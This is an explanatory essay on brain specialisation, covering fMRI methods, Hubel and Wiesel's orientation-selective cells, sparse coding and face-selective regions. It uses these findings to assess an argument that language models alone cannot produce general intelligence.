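# Specialised Brain Regions and the Argument That Human Intelligence Is More Than Language Processing

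## The argument and the terms it uses

The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has areas that do different jobs. Some of its neurons, the cells that carry signals as brief electrical pulses, respond to lines at a particular angle. Patches of cortex respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and another set of areas, mostly on the left side, handles language. Neuroscientists call this division of labour functional specialisation. Since the arrival of large language models, which are artificial neural networks that learn to predict text, several scientists and writers have based an argument about intelligence on this specialisation. The argument has six steps, and it reaches a modest conclusion about people and a bolder one about machines.

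1. Much of what the human brain does intelligently is the work of regions specialised for something other than language.
2. The regions that process language are not the regions that reason, and reasoning survives their destruction.
3. So human intelligence is not reducible to language processing.
4. A language model reproduces only what the language regions do.
5. General intelligence needs the other capacities too.
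6. So language modelling alone cannot produce general intelligence.

Step 3 is the claim about people, and step 6 is the claim about machines. Step 6 rests on steps 4 and 5 and on the finding in steps 1 and 2 that the brain does much of its other work outside the language regions, but not on step 3. A reader can therefore accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 6, because a network trained on text may learn more than the language regions do, or because general intelligence may not need everything a human brain has.

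Recent versions of the argument include The Verge's *Large language mistake*, an essay by Benjamin Riley, and *Language Is Not All You Need*, by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026). The science journalist George Musser (2024) gave an earlier one in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. Musser thought language models had solved language and little else. They had formal linguistic competence, a command of the rules and patterns of a language, but they failed at the rest of the thinking that daily life requires. "We shouldn't expect them to be able to think," the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told Musser. "They're language processors." In a revised text of the article in Scientific American, Kanwisher likens the brain to a Swiss Army knife. If that is right, Musser writes, language models are "a really great corkscrew", which is one of the knife's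 many tools.

The comparison joins step 1 to step 4. Decades of scans and studies of brain damage support the knife half of it, but the corkscrew half is a conjecture about what a network contains after training on text, and scans of human brains can't test it. Musser's list of failings, such as silly mistakes and knowledge that stays frozen after training, describes the models of early 2024. Musser also doesn't go on to step 6. Most of the article is about engineers who are trying to give their systems more modules and a way for the modules to share information.

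Kanwisher's own position is also more complex than the knife analogy suggests. In a 2015 lecture that MIT later put online, Kanwisher showed a similar multi-tool, asked whether human intelligence comes from a set of special-purpose parts or from some all-purpose power, and answered "both". Besides the specialised regions, the brain has frontal and parietal regions, called the multiple demand network, that become active in almost any difficult task.

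### Three senses of "reducible"

The phrase "reducible to language processing" covers three different claims. *Identity* is the claim that thinking is language processing, so reasoning means running the language system, perhaps silently. *Dependence* is the claim that nobody can think without language, whatever thinking consists of. *Sufficiency* is the claim that a good enough language processor would have every other ability as well. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, come close to sufficiency. They argue that a powerful enough learner exposed to language, biological or artificial, ends up with a compressed model of the world, because a language carries concepts that generations of speakers have worked out. Their claim covers many of the structures that support human thought, but not every other ability.

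Identity implies both dependence and sufficiency. If thinking were language processing, a person who lost all language would lose all thought. Patients who can still reason after losing their language to a stroke are therefore evidence against both identity and dependence, but not against sufficiency. Chess shows how sufficiency could hold without the other two. The written record of a chess game is not the game itself, and people can play without writing anything down, but a machine that could continue any such record with strong moves would be able to play chess.

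Steps 1 and 2 concern identity where they assign language and other intelligent work to different regions. The second half of step 2 concerns dependence, because it is about reasoning after the language regions are destroyed. Step 3 therefore contradicts identity. If the evidence from patients holds up, it also contradicts dependence, at least for adults who had a language before they fell ill. Steps 4 and 6 contradict sufficiency. Step 5 uses "reducible" in none of these senses and depends on what general intelligence is.

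### Two centuries of dispute over localisation

The idea that the mind has parts, each with its own place in the brain, goes back to the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828). Gall felt the bumps on people's skulls, tried to match them to individual abilities, and inferred 27 mental faculties, including filial piety and veneration. This was phrenology, and its method was worthless, but Kanwisher finds "a kernel of the right idea" in it. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut out parts of the brains of pigeons and rabbits and found that it made little difference which part was missing. He concluded that all the faculties of sensation and will occupy the same place in the cerebral hemispheres. Kanwisher suspects that poor experimental methods contributed to that result.

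Gall's ideas lacked respectable support until 1861, when Paul Broca told the Society of Anthropology in Paris that the left frontal lobe is the seat of speech. His evidence was a patient known as Tan, after the only syllable he could say. Tan had damage to the lower part of his left frontal lobe but had kept many mental faculties other than speech, which makes his case a precursor of step 2.

By the early twentieth century most researchers agreed that basic sensation and movement have regions of their own, and the debate moved to higher abilities. The American psychologist Karl Lashley sided with Flourens after experiments in which rats' memory loss for a maze depended on how much cortex he removed and hardly at all on which part. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the case for specialisation with criteria for mental modules, although he applied them to perception and language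 and doubted that general reasoning had a module. His opponents included David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who argued that the mind spreads its processing across many simple units and built artificial neural networks to show how. Today's language models descend from that work.

Both camps had little data from living human brains. Kanwisher's lecture includes a map that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield published in 1957, based on electrical recording and stimulation during epilepsy surgery. The map has six labelled regions, one of them labelled "interpretive". By 1990, studies of patients with brain damage had added a few broad areas for language, attention and face recognition.

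### What fMRI measures

Much of the mapping of specialised brain regions after 1990 was done with functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When neurons fire, blood flow to the area rises and brings more extra oxygen than they use. This lowers the share of local haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. The scanner detects the change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. It produces a number for each of tens of thousands of small blocks of brain, called voxels, about once every two seconds. A single number can't be interpreted on its own, so researchers compare a voxel's signal in two conditions, such as when a person looks at faces and when the same person looks at objects.

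A voxel 3 millimetres on a side holds about 430,000 neurons, and fMRI combines their activity into one value. This estimate uses a density of 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which researchers counted in a fragment of human cortex, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. fMRI is also slow. *Cross-species neuroscience* (Barron, Mars and colleagues, 2020) reports that neurons in the visual cortex fire within a tenth of a second of a flash of light, whereas the fMRI signal peaks about five seconds after the flash. The separate steps in understanding a sentence take a few tens of milliseconds each, so an ordinary fMRI study cannot tell them apart. The paper also reports that the signal rises roughly in proportion to the firing rate of neurons, at least over a limited range.

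Brains also differ in layout from person to person, so averaging over many of them blurs small regions. Kanwisher's laboratory got round this with a functional localiser, a short scan that finds a given region in each person by comparing two conditions. The researchers then measure how that region responds to new material. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) brings the results together. It describes regions for faces, places, bodies and written words, and one for thinking about what another person is thinking, all present in essentially every healthy person. The face, place and body regions respond about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else. A region's selectivity is the degree to which it responds more to one kind of input than to others.

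Kanwisher and Paul Downing also screened 20 categories of object, including snakes, tools, food and cars, and found no specialised regions beyond those for faces, places and bodies. The 2010 paper therefore claims that "at least a few" regions are highly specialised, and leaves open how much of the brain is like them. It reports that two hundred years of work had produced no consensus on language. Five years later, the lecture presented language regions that responded to sentences but did not respond during arithmetic, music or tests of working memory. So step 1 had good support from scans some years before step 2 did.

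Recent work has made the fMRI signal harder to interpret. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use alongside the signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and other tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant response, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In the comparison between arithmetic and a control task, this mismatch affected 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. But averaged across the areas where the signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, close to the two-to-one ratio that the standard account predicts. The case for specialised regions relies mostly on rises averaged over a whole region, so the mismatch probably weakens it much less than one might expect from the 40% figure.

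Step 2 is more open to challenge, because part of its support is that the fMRI signal in language regions stays flat while people do other things. *Task-evoked deactivations* found that during a demanding task, the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, rose in some regions where the fMRI signal stayed level or fell, including the right lateral prefrontal cortex. A flat signal is therefore weaker evidence that a region is idle than it might seem. fMRI also cannot show whether a region's activity contributes to what the person is doing. To test that, researchers need to study people with brain damage or deliberately disrupt a region, which is why step 2 depends so heavily on evidence from people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage.

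### Next-token prediction

Step 4 is about what a language model reproduces, and the place to start is how one learns. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the software compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and adds up the error over the whole text:

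$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. A correct token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the error, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Backpropagation then traces the error back through the model's computations to find how much each weight contributed. The software adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over as many as trillions of tokens.

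Most language models are transformers, the "T" in GPT. Their main mechanism is attention. When the network processes a pronoun, for example, it gives high values to the nouns the pronoun might refer to and low values to other words. No value is exactly zero, because backpropagation cannot work through an abrupt jump. To write, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. The weights no longer change at this stage, which is what Musser meant by a frozen store of knowledge.

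The error formula measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote using their whole brains, and it has no separate term for grammar, arithmetic or geography. To reliably predict the token that follows "17 × 24 =", a model must either have stored the answer or have some way to work it out. Step 4 is therefore the claim that training a network to predict well gives it the skills of the language regions and no others, and only studies of networks can confirm or refute that.

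Because step 6 includes the word "alone," it could still be true if a hybrid system, with a language model as one part, reached general intelligence. OpenAI's products, as Musser described them, already connected the language model to separate tools for mathematics and internet search, and other companies had begun to combine text with images.

### What "general intelligence" means

The oldest technical meaning comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a study that compared schoolchildren's examination grades with their ability to tell apart two tones, two flashes of light or two weights. Most pairs of scores were positively correlated, even when the tasks seemed unrelated. Spearman inferred a general factor, *g*, along with specific factors for abilities that were less related to the others. According to *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026), the debate over artificial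 general intelligence, or AGI, has made little reference to this literature. But *g* would not settle step 5, because it describes how scores vary together across people, not which capacities a mind must have.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes this definition as attractive because it is only loosely tied to human likeness or to having a body. Under this definition, step 5 is an open question, since a system with nothing resembling a face region or a place region might achieve the same goals in another way.

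In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure it with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, covering the abilities listed in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used inventory of human cognitive abilities. The result is a score from 0 to 100%. This definition makes step 5 true almost by stipulation, because a system has to do well across the whole human range to count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 did not pass. They scored high on knowledge but had critical weaknesses elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. The same paper shows that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen.

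In 2019, François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Frozen weights look like a serious handicap by that measure, whatever a model can already do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that Chollet calls human cognition "general" only in a limited sense. It rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. If that objection is right, the specialised regions of the human brain show what one species came to rely on, and step 5 needs a further reason to think that every general intelligence must have the same capacities.

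## Cells that detect lines

Step 1 of the argument is about regions, but specialisation in the brain is best understood in single cells. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the head where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, fire rapidly when a line at a particular angle appears in one small part of the scene. They fire weakly or not at all when the line is rotated by 90 degrees.

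### Receptive fields

A cell's receptive field is the part of the retina, or of the scene in front of the eye, where light can change how fast the cell fires. In the early 1950s Stephen Kuffler mapped these fields for cells in the cat's retina and found that they were round. In an "on-centre" cell, light on a central disc raises the firing rate, and light on the surrounding ring lowers it. "Off-centre" cells do the reverse. Signals from these cells reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain whose cells also have round fields. Because these fields are round, a line through the middle of one has the same effect at any angle.

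In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, began to follow these signals into the cortex of cats. For about a month, their spots of light drew hardly any response from the cells. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that a cell then went off "like a machine gun" as they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles.

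*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes experiments on 24 cats. Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised each cat, kept its eyes still with a muscle relaxant, and lowered a fine tungsten wire into the cortex to pick up the pulses of one cell at a time. Then they shone small spots of light on different points of the retina and marked on paper where the light raised or lowered the cell's firing rate. Their findings come from 45 cells, which they observed for two to nine hours each.

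One of these cells responded weakly to a spot one degree across in the middle of its field, and not at all to a large spot that covered the whole field. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) A vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight long, made it fire strongly. A horizontal slit of the same size had no effect, even though it crossed the same central point. The map of the field explains these responses. Light raised the cell's firing rate in a tall, narrow central strip and lowered it on either side. A vertical slit filled the strip and missed the flanks, while a horizontal one covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks, so the two effects cancelled.

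### Simple and complex cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) extended the work to 303 cells in 40 cats and sorted them into two kinds. The 233 simple cells had fields with excitatory and inhibitory areas separated by straight boundaries. Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict how a simple cell would respond to any other shape from a map made with small spots. The response depended on both the position and the angle of a line, and a tilt of more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened it greatly or abolished it.

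The other 70 cells were complex cells, whose fields could not be mapped with spots in this way. They responded to a line at the right angle almost anywhere in the field. One cell responded to a vertical edge at any point along a stretch of about 16 degrees, but not when light filled the whole field. A complex cell's firing therefore depends much more on a line's angle than on its exact position.

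Monkeys have much the same cells as cats. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, recorded from six spider monkeys and sixteen macaques. Of 272 cells in the macaques, 177 were complex and only 25 were definitely simple, although the electrodes probably missed many simple cells because they are small. Another 53 responded less, or stopped responding, when the line grew too long. Most monkey cells had smaller receptive fields than the cat's and responded to a narrower range of angles. Hubel and Wiesel were surprised by how little colour mattered. Most of the cells that were highly selective for angle responded in much the same way to light of any wavelength.

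Hubel and Wiesel suggested a circuit that could produce long fields from round ones. In this circuit, several on-centre cells in the lateral geniculate body have fields that lie in a row, and all of them excite the same cortical cell. A slit of light along the row covers every centre, so the inputs all fire together. A slit across the row covers one centre and falls partly on the inhibitory rings of its neighbours, so the cortical cell receives much less excitation. The cortical cell therefore has a preferred angle, at which it fires most, although none of its inputs has one. A complex cell could arise in a similar way, if it received signals from many simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions. An edge at that angle anywhere in the combined area would excite at least one of them.

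Hubel and Wiesel called these schemes tentative. Nearly twenty years later, Hubel still considered the circuit unknown and added that monkeys seem to have too few simple cells for the scheme to work as drawn. Some of the monkeys' complex cells may directly combine the inputs from cells with round receptive fields.

### How preferred angle changes across the cortex

Cells with the same preferred angle sit together. When Hubel and Wiesel inserted an electrode straight down through the cat's cortex, every cell they recorded had the same preferred angle. When they inserted it at a slant, the preferred angle changed along its path. They concluded that the cortex contains columns of cells that share a preferred angle, each column perhaps half a millimetre wide at the surface.

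In the monkey, the changes could be very regular. Along one slanting track in a spider monkey, Hubel and Wiesel counted 52 shifts in preferred angle, which averaged 13 degrees and were about 0.04 millimetres apart. After 18 shifts, at a depth of about a millimetre, the angle had turned through 180 degrees and was vertical again. After that, the direction of turning occasionally reversed, and in 1981 Hubel could not explain why.

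An fMRI voxel 3 millimetres on a side contains several sets of cells covering every line angle, so its total signal should change little as a line rotates, however selective the individual cells are. The face and place regions show up in ordinary scans because cells with similar responses cluster over a much larger area. A voxel that responds equally to two tasks may also contain a separate set of cells for each task, and this could be true of voxels in the multiple demand network.

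### Tuning curves

A tuning curve gives a cell's firing rate at each angle. One convenient formula is

$$r(\theta) = b + A\,e^{\kappa(\cos 2(\theta-\theta_0)-1)}$$

Here $r$ is the cell's firing rate in impulses per second, $\theta$ is the angle of the line and $\theta_0$ is the preferred angle. The cell fires at the background rate $b$ when nothing excites it, $A$ is the most a line can add to that rate, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the curve narrower. The cosine includes a factor of 2 because a line turned through 180 degrees is the same line.

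This example uses $b = 2$, $A = 40$ and $\kappa = 2$. The background rate is realistic, since Hubel and Wiesel measured between 0.1 and 10 impulses per second in cells when the light was not changing.

| Angle from the preferred one | Exponent | Share of $A$ added | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| 45° | −2 | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| 90° | −4 | 0.018 | 2.7 |

The cell fires about 15 times as fast for its best line as for its worst, and that ratio is one measure of its selectivity. Many real cells have narrower curves. With $\kappa = 2$, the added response is still half its maximum when the line is tilted 25 degrees from the peak, whereas a much smaller tilt usually silenced or greatly weakened the cat's simple cells. With $\kappa = 20$, the added response falls to half its maximum at about 8 degrees.

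### Why one cell is not enough

A cell's firing rate depends on a line's strength as well as its angle. Suppose a fainter line lowers $A$ and changes nothing else. A line faint enough to cut $A$ from 40 to 5.4 then produces 7.4 impulses per second at the preferred angle, the same rate as a full-strength line 45 degrees away. This cell's rate alone is therefore not enough to tell the two lines apart.

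Other cells can settle the matter. The table gives the rates of three cells with the same curve but different preferred angles.

| Line shown | Cell with preferred angle 0° | Cell with preferred angle +45° | Cell with preferred angle −45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, at 0° | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Strong, at +45° | 7.4 | 42 | 2.7 |
| Strong, at −45° | 7.4 | 2.7 | 42 |

The 0° cell fires at the same rate for all three lines. Adding the +45° cell distinguishes the strong line at +45° from the other two, but the faint line and the strong line at −45° still produce the same pair of rates. Each line has its own pattern only when the −45° cell is included too. The cells' relative rates then show the line's angle, and their overall level of firing shows its strength. Real cells also vary in their response to the same stimulus, so the brain presumably uses far more than three.

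Hubel made a similar point in 1981, saying that the cells are "best not thought of as 'line detectors'" because each responds to the direction of a short segment, which could just as well belong to a curve. He added that if seeing a line depends on such cells at all, it depends on a set of them, and that how later stages combine their signals was "still a complete mystery". The common name for these cells, which this section's heading also uses, is therefore a little too strong.

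### Kittens raised with stripes

Hubel and Wiesel's work did not settle how much this selectivity depends on what an animal sees when it is young. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) built on an experiment by Hirsch and Spinelli, who had raised kittens with vertical stripes in front of one eye and horizontal stripes in front of the other. In 20 of the 21 cells with long receptive fields, the preferred angle closely matched the stripes seen by the eye that the cell responded to.

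Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped cylinder. One kitten saw only vertical stripes and the other only horizontal ones. According to *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973), after almost 300 hours of stripes in their first five months, the kittens had no cells that responded to lines at right angles to those they had seen. Almost all the cells had preferred angles within 45 degrees of the stripes. The recordings showed no silent patches of cortex, which counts against the idea that the unused cells had died.

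The kittens' behaviour changed too. According to an article from Caltech, when someone waved an upright stick, the kitten raised with vertical stripes came to play with it, while the other looked about vacantly. When the stick was held level, their reactions reversed.

Later studies found smaller and less consistent effects. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reviews the conflicting early recordings, in which some researchers found no cells for the unseen angle and others found no effect of rearing. Sampling may explain part of the conflict, because an electrode records only from cells along its track. Optical imaging covers a much larger area by using a camera to detect signs of activity across the surface of the cortex. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer used it and found that the area devoted to the angle the animals had seen grew by roughly 60%.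 *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that in the largest expansions the seen angle took up to twice as much cortex as the angle perpendicular to it, a big change that still leaves a good deal of cortex for the unseen angle.

The timing of visual experience also matters. In *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex*, eight kittens grew up normally and then spent two weeks in goggles that let them see only vertical contours. A disproportionately large area of cortex then responded to vertical contours. The effect was strongest in the kitten that began wearing the goggles 27 days after birth. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports inconsistent results with stationary stripes. At first, three of four kittens had too much cortex responding to the angle they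 saw, and the fourth had too little. With longer exposure, the excess often disappeared or reversed.

The selectivity probably does not start with experience either, since researchers generally accept that some cells have a preferred angle before an animal has seen anything. Normal animals also devote extra cortex to horizontal and vertical lines, which are common in natural scenes. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms* cites evidence that this bias is even stronger in animals raised in the dark, so visual experience seems to adjust a map that is already there.

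### Sparse coding

None of this explains why the cells should respond to lines in the first place. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that lines are an economical way to describe natural images. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns, each present in some amount, and searched for the patterns that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

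$I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at each point, $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th pattern, and $a_i$ is the amount of it in the patch. The squared part measures how far the sum of patterns differs from the real image. The part with $\lambda$ is a penalty for using patterns, where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the amounts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. One choice for $S$ is $\log(1+x^2)$, which penalises a few large amounts less than many moderate ones. With $\sigma = 1$, $S$ is 1.61 for one pattern with an amount of 2, but totals 2.77 for four patterns with an amount of 1 each, although the sum of the squared amounts is 4 in both cases. The method is called sparse coding because the penalty favours descriptions in which most of the amounts are close to zero.

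The program alternated between finding the amounts that made $E$ smallest for each patch and altering the patterns slightly to reduce $E$ further. Olshausen and Field ran it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes, with 192 patterns that started out random. The patterns turned into short bars and edges at many angles, each confined to a small part of the patch. These features are also typical of simple-cell receptive fields, which *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* describes as oriented, localised and responsive to only a limited range of spatial detail.

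The program found lines without being instructed to look for them, because natural scenes are full of contours and a single short edge in the right place can describe many pixels that would otherwise take many dots. This result depends on requiring the description to be economical. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns that capture the most variation, has no such requirement. It produces patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like the receptive fields of cortical cells.

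*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* applies the sparse coding model to abnormal visual input, including striped rearing, and finds that it can predict how receptive fields change. The model therefore does more than match normal cells, but this doesn't prove that the cortex follows the same procedure. If kittens have selective cells before they see anything, learning from scenes cannot be the whole explanation. Evolution may have reached a similar solution, or spontaneous activity in the developing visual system may begin to shape these cells. The 1996 model also accounts only for cells resembling simple cells, and complex cells need a further mechanism, such as the learning model in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*.

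### Line detection and the six steps

Cells that detect lines are specialised for something other than language, since cats and monkeys have them too. But step 1 is about what the human brain does *intelligently*, and someone who thinks human intelligence is essentially linguistic can reply that detecting edges is part of seeing, not thinking. An ability people share with cats also does little to explain what sets human intelligence apart. Step 1 needs better examples, from regions whose work is closer to recognising, remembering or reasoning.

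Sparse coding complicates the claim about machines. A program following a general rule for economical description developed line-selective units from photographs, although nobody had designed a part for lines. A specialised mechanism in the brain is therefore weak evidence that engineers would have to build the same mechanism into a machine, although face and place regions may have a different origin. The program did need images, however. The same rule applied to text would find regularities in text, and the work on line cells does not show how much of what can be learned from images can also be learned from words.

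## Regions that respond to faces and bodies

Cells that respond to faces cluster in patches of cortex large enough for an ordinary brain scan to detect, unlike cells that respond to lines at one particular angle. The best-known patch, the fusiform face area, is on the underside of the brain, just above the cerebellum. Other patches respond to bodies. Recognising a person is closer to what most people mean by intelligence than detecting an edge is.

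### How a functional localiser works

The fusiform face area has no visible border and its exact position differs from one brain to the next, so researchers find it by its responses. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, describe a localiser that finds 14 regions in 14 minutes of scanning. Volunteers watch three-second film clips of faces, bodies, scenes, objects or strings of consonants. At the same time, they listen to stories, sums or unintelligible speech and answer a question about each. Over five scans, every kind of clip accompanies every kind of sound equally often, so researchers can separate the effects of sight and sound.

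To find the face area, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The volunteer watches 22-second blocks of face clips and 22-second blocks of object clips.
2. Software compares each voxel's signal with the slow rise and fall that a response should produce, and estimates how strongly the voxel responded to faces and to objects.
3. Within a zone where earlier studies usually found the face area, the software ranks the voxels by how statistically reliable the difference is.
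4. The top 10% of these voxels become that person's face area.
5. The researchers measure the responses of those voxels in scans that played no part in choosing them.

The zone in step 3 has to be large because the region's position varies so much from person to person, so most of the zone is ordinary cortex. Marvi and colleagues started with the most selective voxel in each zone and added the others one at a time. With the top 10% of voxels included, most regions still responded about twice as strongly to their preferred input as to anything else. With the whole zone included, every region was only weakly selective. A study that used the same anatomical zone for everyone, without finding the region in each person, would mostly measure the cortex around the region.

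Step 5 keeps noise from making voxels look selective when they aren't. Suppose a zone has 1,000 voxels, all of which truly respond at a level of 1.0 to both faces and objects. Noise makes the measured difference between the two responses vary across voxels in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100 voxels with the largest differences will then average about 1.44 for faces and 0.56 for objects. They look highly selective only because the researchers chose them for their large measured differences. In a second scan the noise is different, and the same voxels average about 1.0 for both. Marvi and colleagues therefore use the odd-numbered scans to choose voxels and the even-numbered scans to measure their responses, then do the reverse and average the two results.

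### A measure of selectivity

A simple index expresses how selective a cell or a region is:

$$S = \frac{R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{preferred}} + R_{\text{other}}}$$

$R_{\text{preferred}}$ is the response to the preferred kind of input and $R_{\text{other}}$ is the response to the comparison. The index is 0 when the two responses are equal and 1 when only the preferred input produces a response. Kanwisher illustrates a twofold difference with a signal that rises by 2% for the preferred category and 1% for another, relative to its level while the person looks at a small cross. The index is then (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. The line cell in the earlier example, which fired 42 times a second for its best line and 2.7 times for its worst, scores 0.88. The imaginary region made of noise scores 0.44, which is higher than the real one, so an index is informative only if it is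 calculated from separate data.

The index also fails when a signal drops below its baseline. If the signal rose 2% for faces and fell 0.2% for objects, the index would be 1.22, which has no sensible interpretation.

An index of 0.33 also does not show what the individual cells in a region are doing. The scanner would give much the same reading whether every cell fired twice as much for faces as for objects, or half the cells fired only for faces and the other half fired equally for faces and objects.

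### The fusiform face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces. Faces differ from common objects in many ways, any of which could have caused this result, so the researchers ran further comparisons in the area they had found in each person.

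| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Two-tone pictures of faces, intact or scrambled | The area responds to simple features such as patches of light and dark |
| Faces or houses, both from the front | It responds whenever people look at different members of one category |
| Faces with the hair hidden, or hands | It responds to anything human or alive |
| Faces or hands, while people judge whether successive pictures match | Faces simply attract more attention |

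The area responded more to intact faces every time. Five people took the first two tests and another five took the third. The matching task required people to attend to hands as well as faces, so a difference in interest is unlikely to explain the result. None of these comparisons would be convincing alone. The second test, for example, compared faces with houses, which are not alive, so the area might respond to living things in general. The argument depends on the same small region responding more to faces in all the tests, and on later studies with more people. Marvi and colleagues found the right fusiform face area in all 20 of their volunteers.

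Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (2000), in *Response Properties of the Human Fusiform Face Area*, then tested which kinds of face this region responds to. They located the area in separate scans and measured its response to several kinds of picture in the same session. Cat faces produced as strong a response as human faces. Faces assembled from simple geometric shapes produced a much weaker response, and ordinary objects the weakest. Covering the eyes made no difference, and eyes alone produced a weaker response than a whole face, so the region isn't simply detecting eyes. Nor is it simply detecting heads, because the response was as strong for a profile as for a front view but declined as the head turned further away.

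Kanwisher reports that the fusiform face area responds more strongly on trials where people detect a face or identify whose it is than on trials where they fail to. Its activity also rises when someone imagines a face with their eyes closed, so it has some role in thinking about faces as well as seeing them. Damage near the region can cause prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition.

### How sharply the brain separates faces from other things

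Besides the fusiform area, Marvi and colleagues looked for two other face regions. These were the occipital face area, which lies further back, and a region in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain. By a strict statistical test, they found these regions on the right side in only 12 and 14 of the 20 people, respectively. A standard localiser that uses still pictures found them in 20 and 17 of the same people, so the low counts are due more to the scan than to the participants' brains.

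The choice of comparison can also affect which face areas appear. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application in functional magnetic resonance* reports that the left fusiform area appeared when the researchers compared faces with houses or landscapes, but not when they compared faces with a mixture of objects. The peak on the left was reproducible in only about half of cases, while the peak on the right was highly reproducible. Marvi and colleagues found the left area in 18 of 20 people when they compared faces with objects, but they counted voxels above a threshold, which is an easier test than finding the same peak twice.

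Electrodes inside the brain detect responses to faces across a much larger area than the patches in a typical scan. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* (Rossion, Jacques and Jonas, 2023) reviews ten years of recordings from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to trace their seizures. The patients saw six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face. Brain activity that was the same for all pictures repeated six times a second, while activity that differed between faces and everything else repeated 1.2 times a second, the rate at which faces appeared. In the first 28 patients, 555 recording points had this slower signal, or 23% of the points in the grey matter on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes.

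The 23% may be too high, because electrical signals can spread a few millimetres through brain tissue. The largest responses clustered in the right fusiform gyrus, only slightly in front of where scans show the face area, so both methods locate the peak in nearly the same place. A scan with a strict threshold may show only that peak and miss a wider area of weaker responses around it.

In *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex*, Engell and McCarthy (2014) recorded from 1,536 electrodes on the surface of 12 patients' brains while the patients looked at faces, isolated eyes, headless bodies and flowers. They counted a site as selective for faces, eyes or bodies if the voltage dip about a fifth of a second after the picture appeared was at least twice as large as the dip for flowers. Sixty-nine sites met this standard. When they required a response twice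 as large as the response to every other category, only 17 sites remained, of which 13 were selective for eyes, three for faces and one for bodies.

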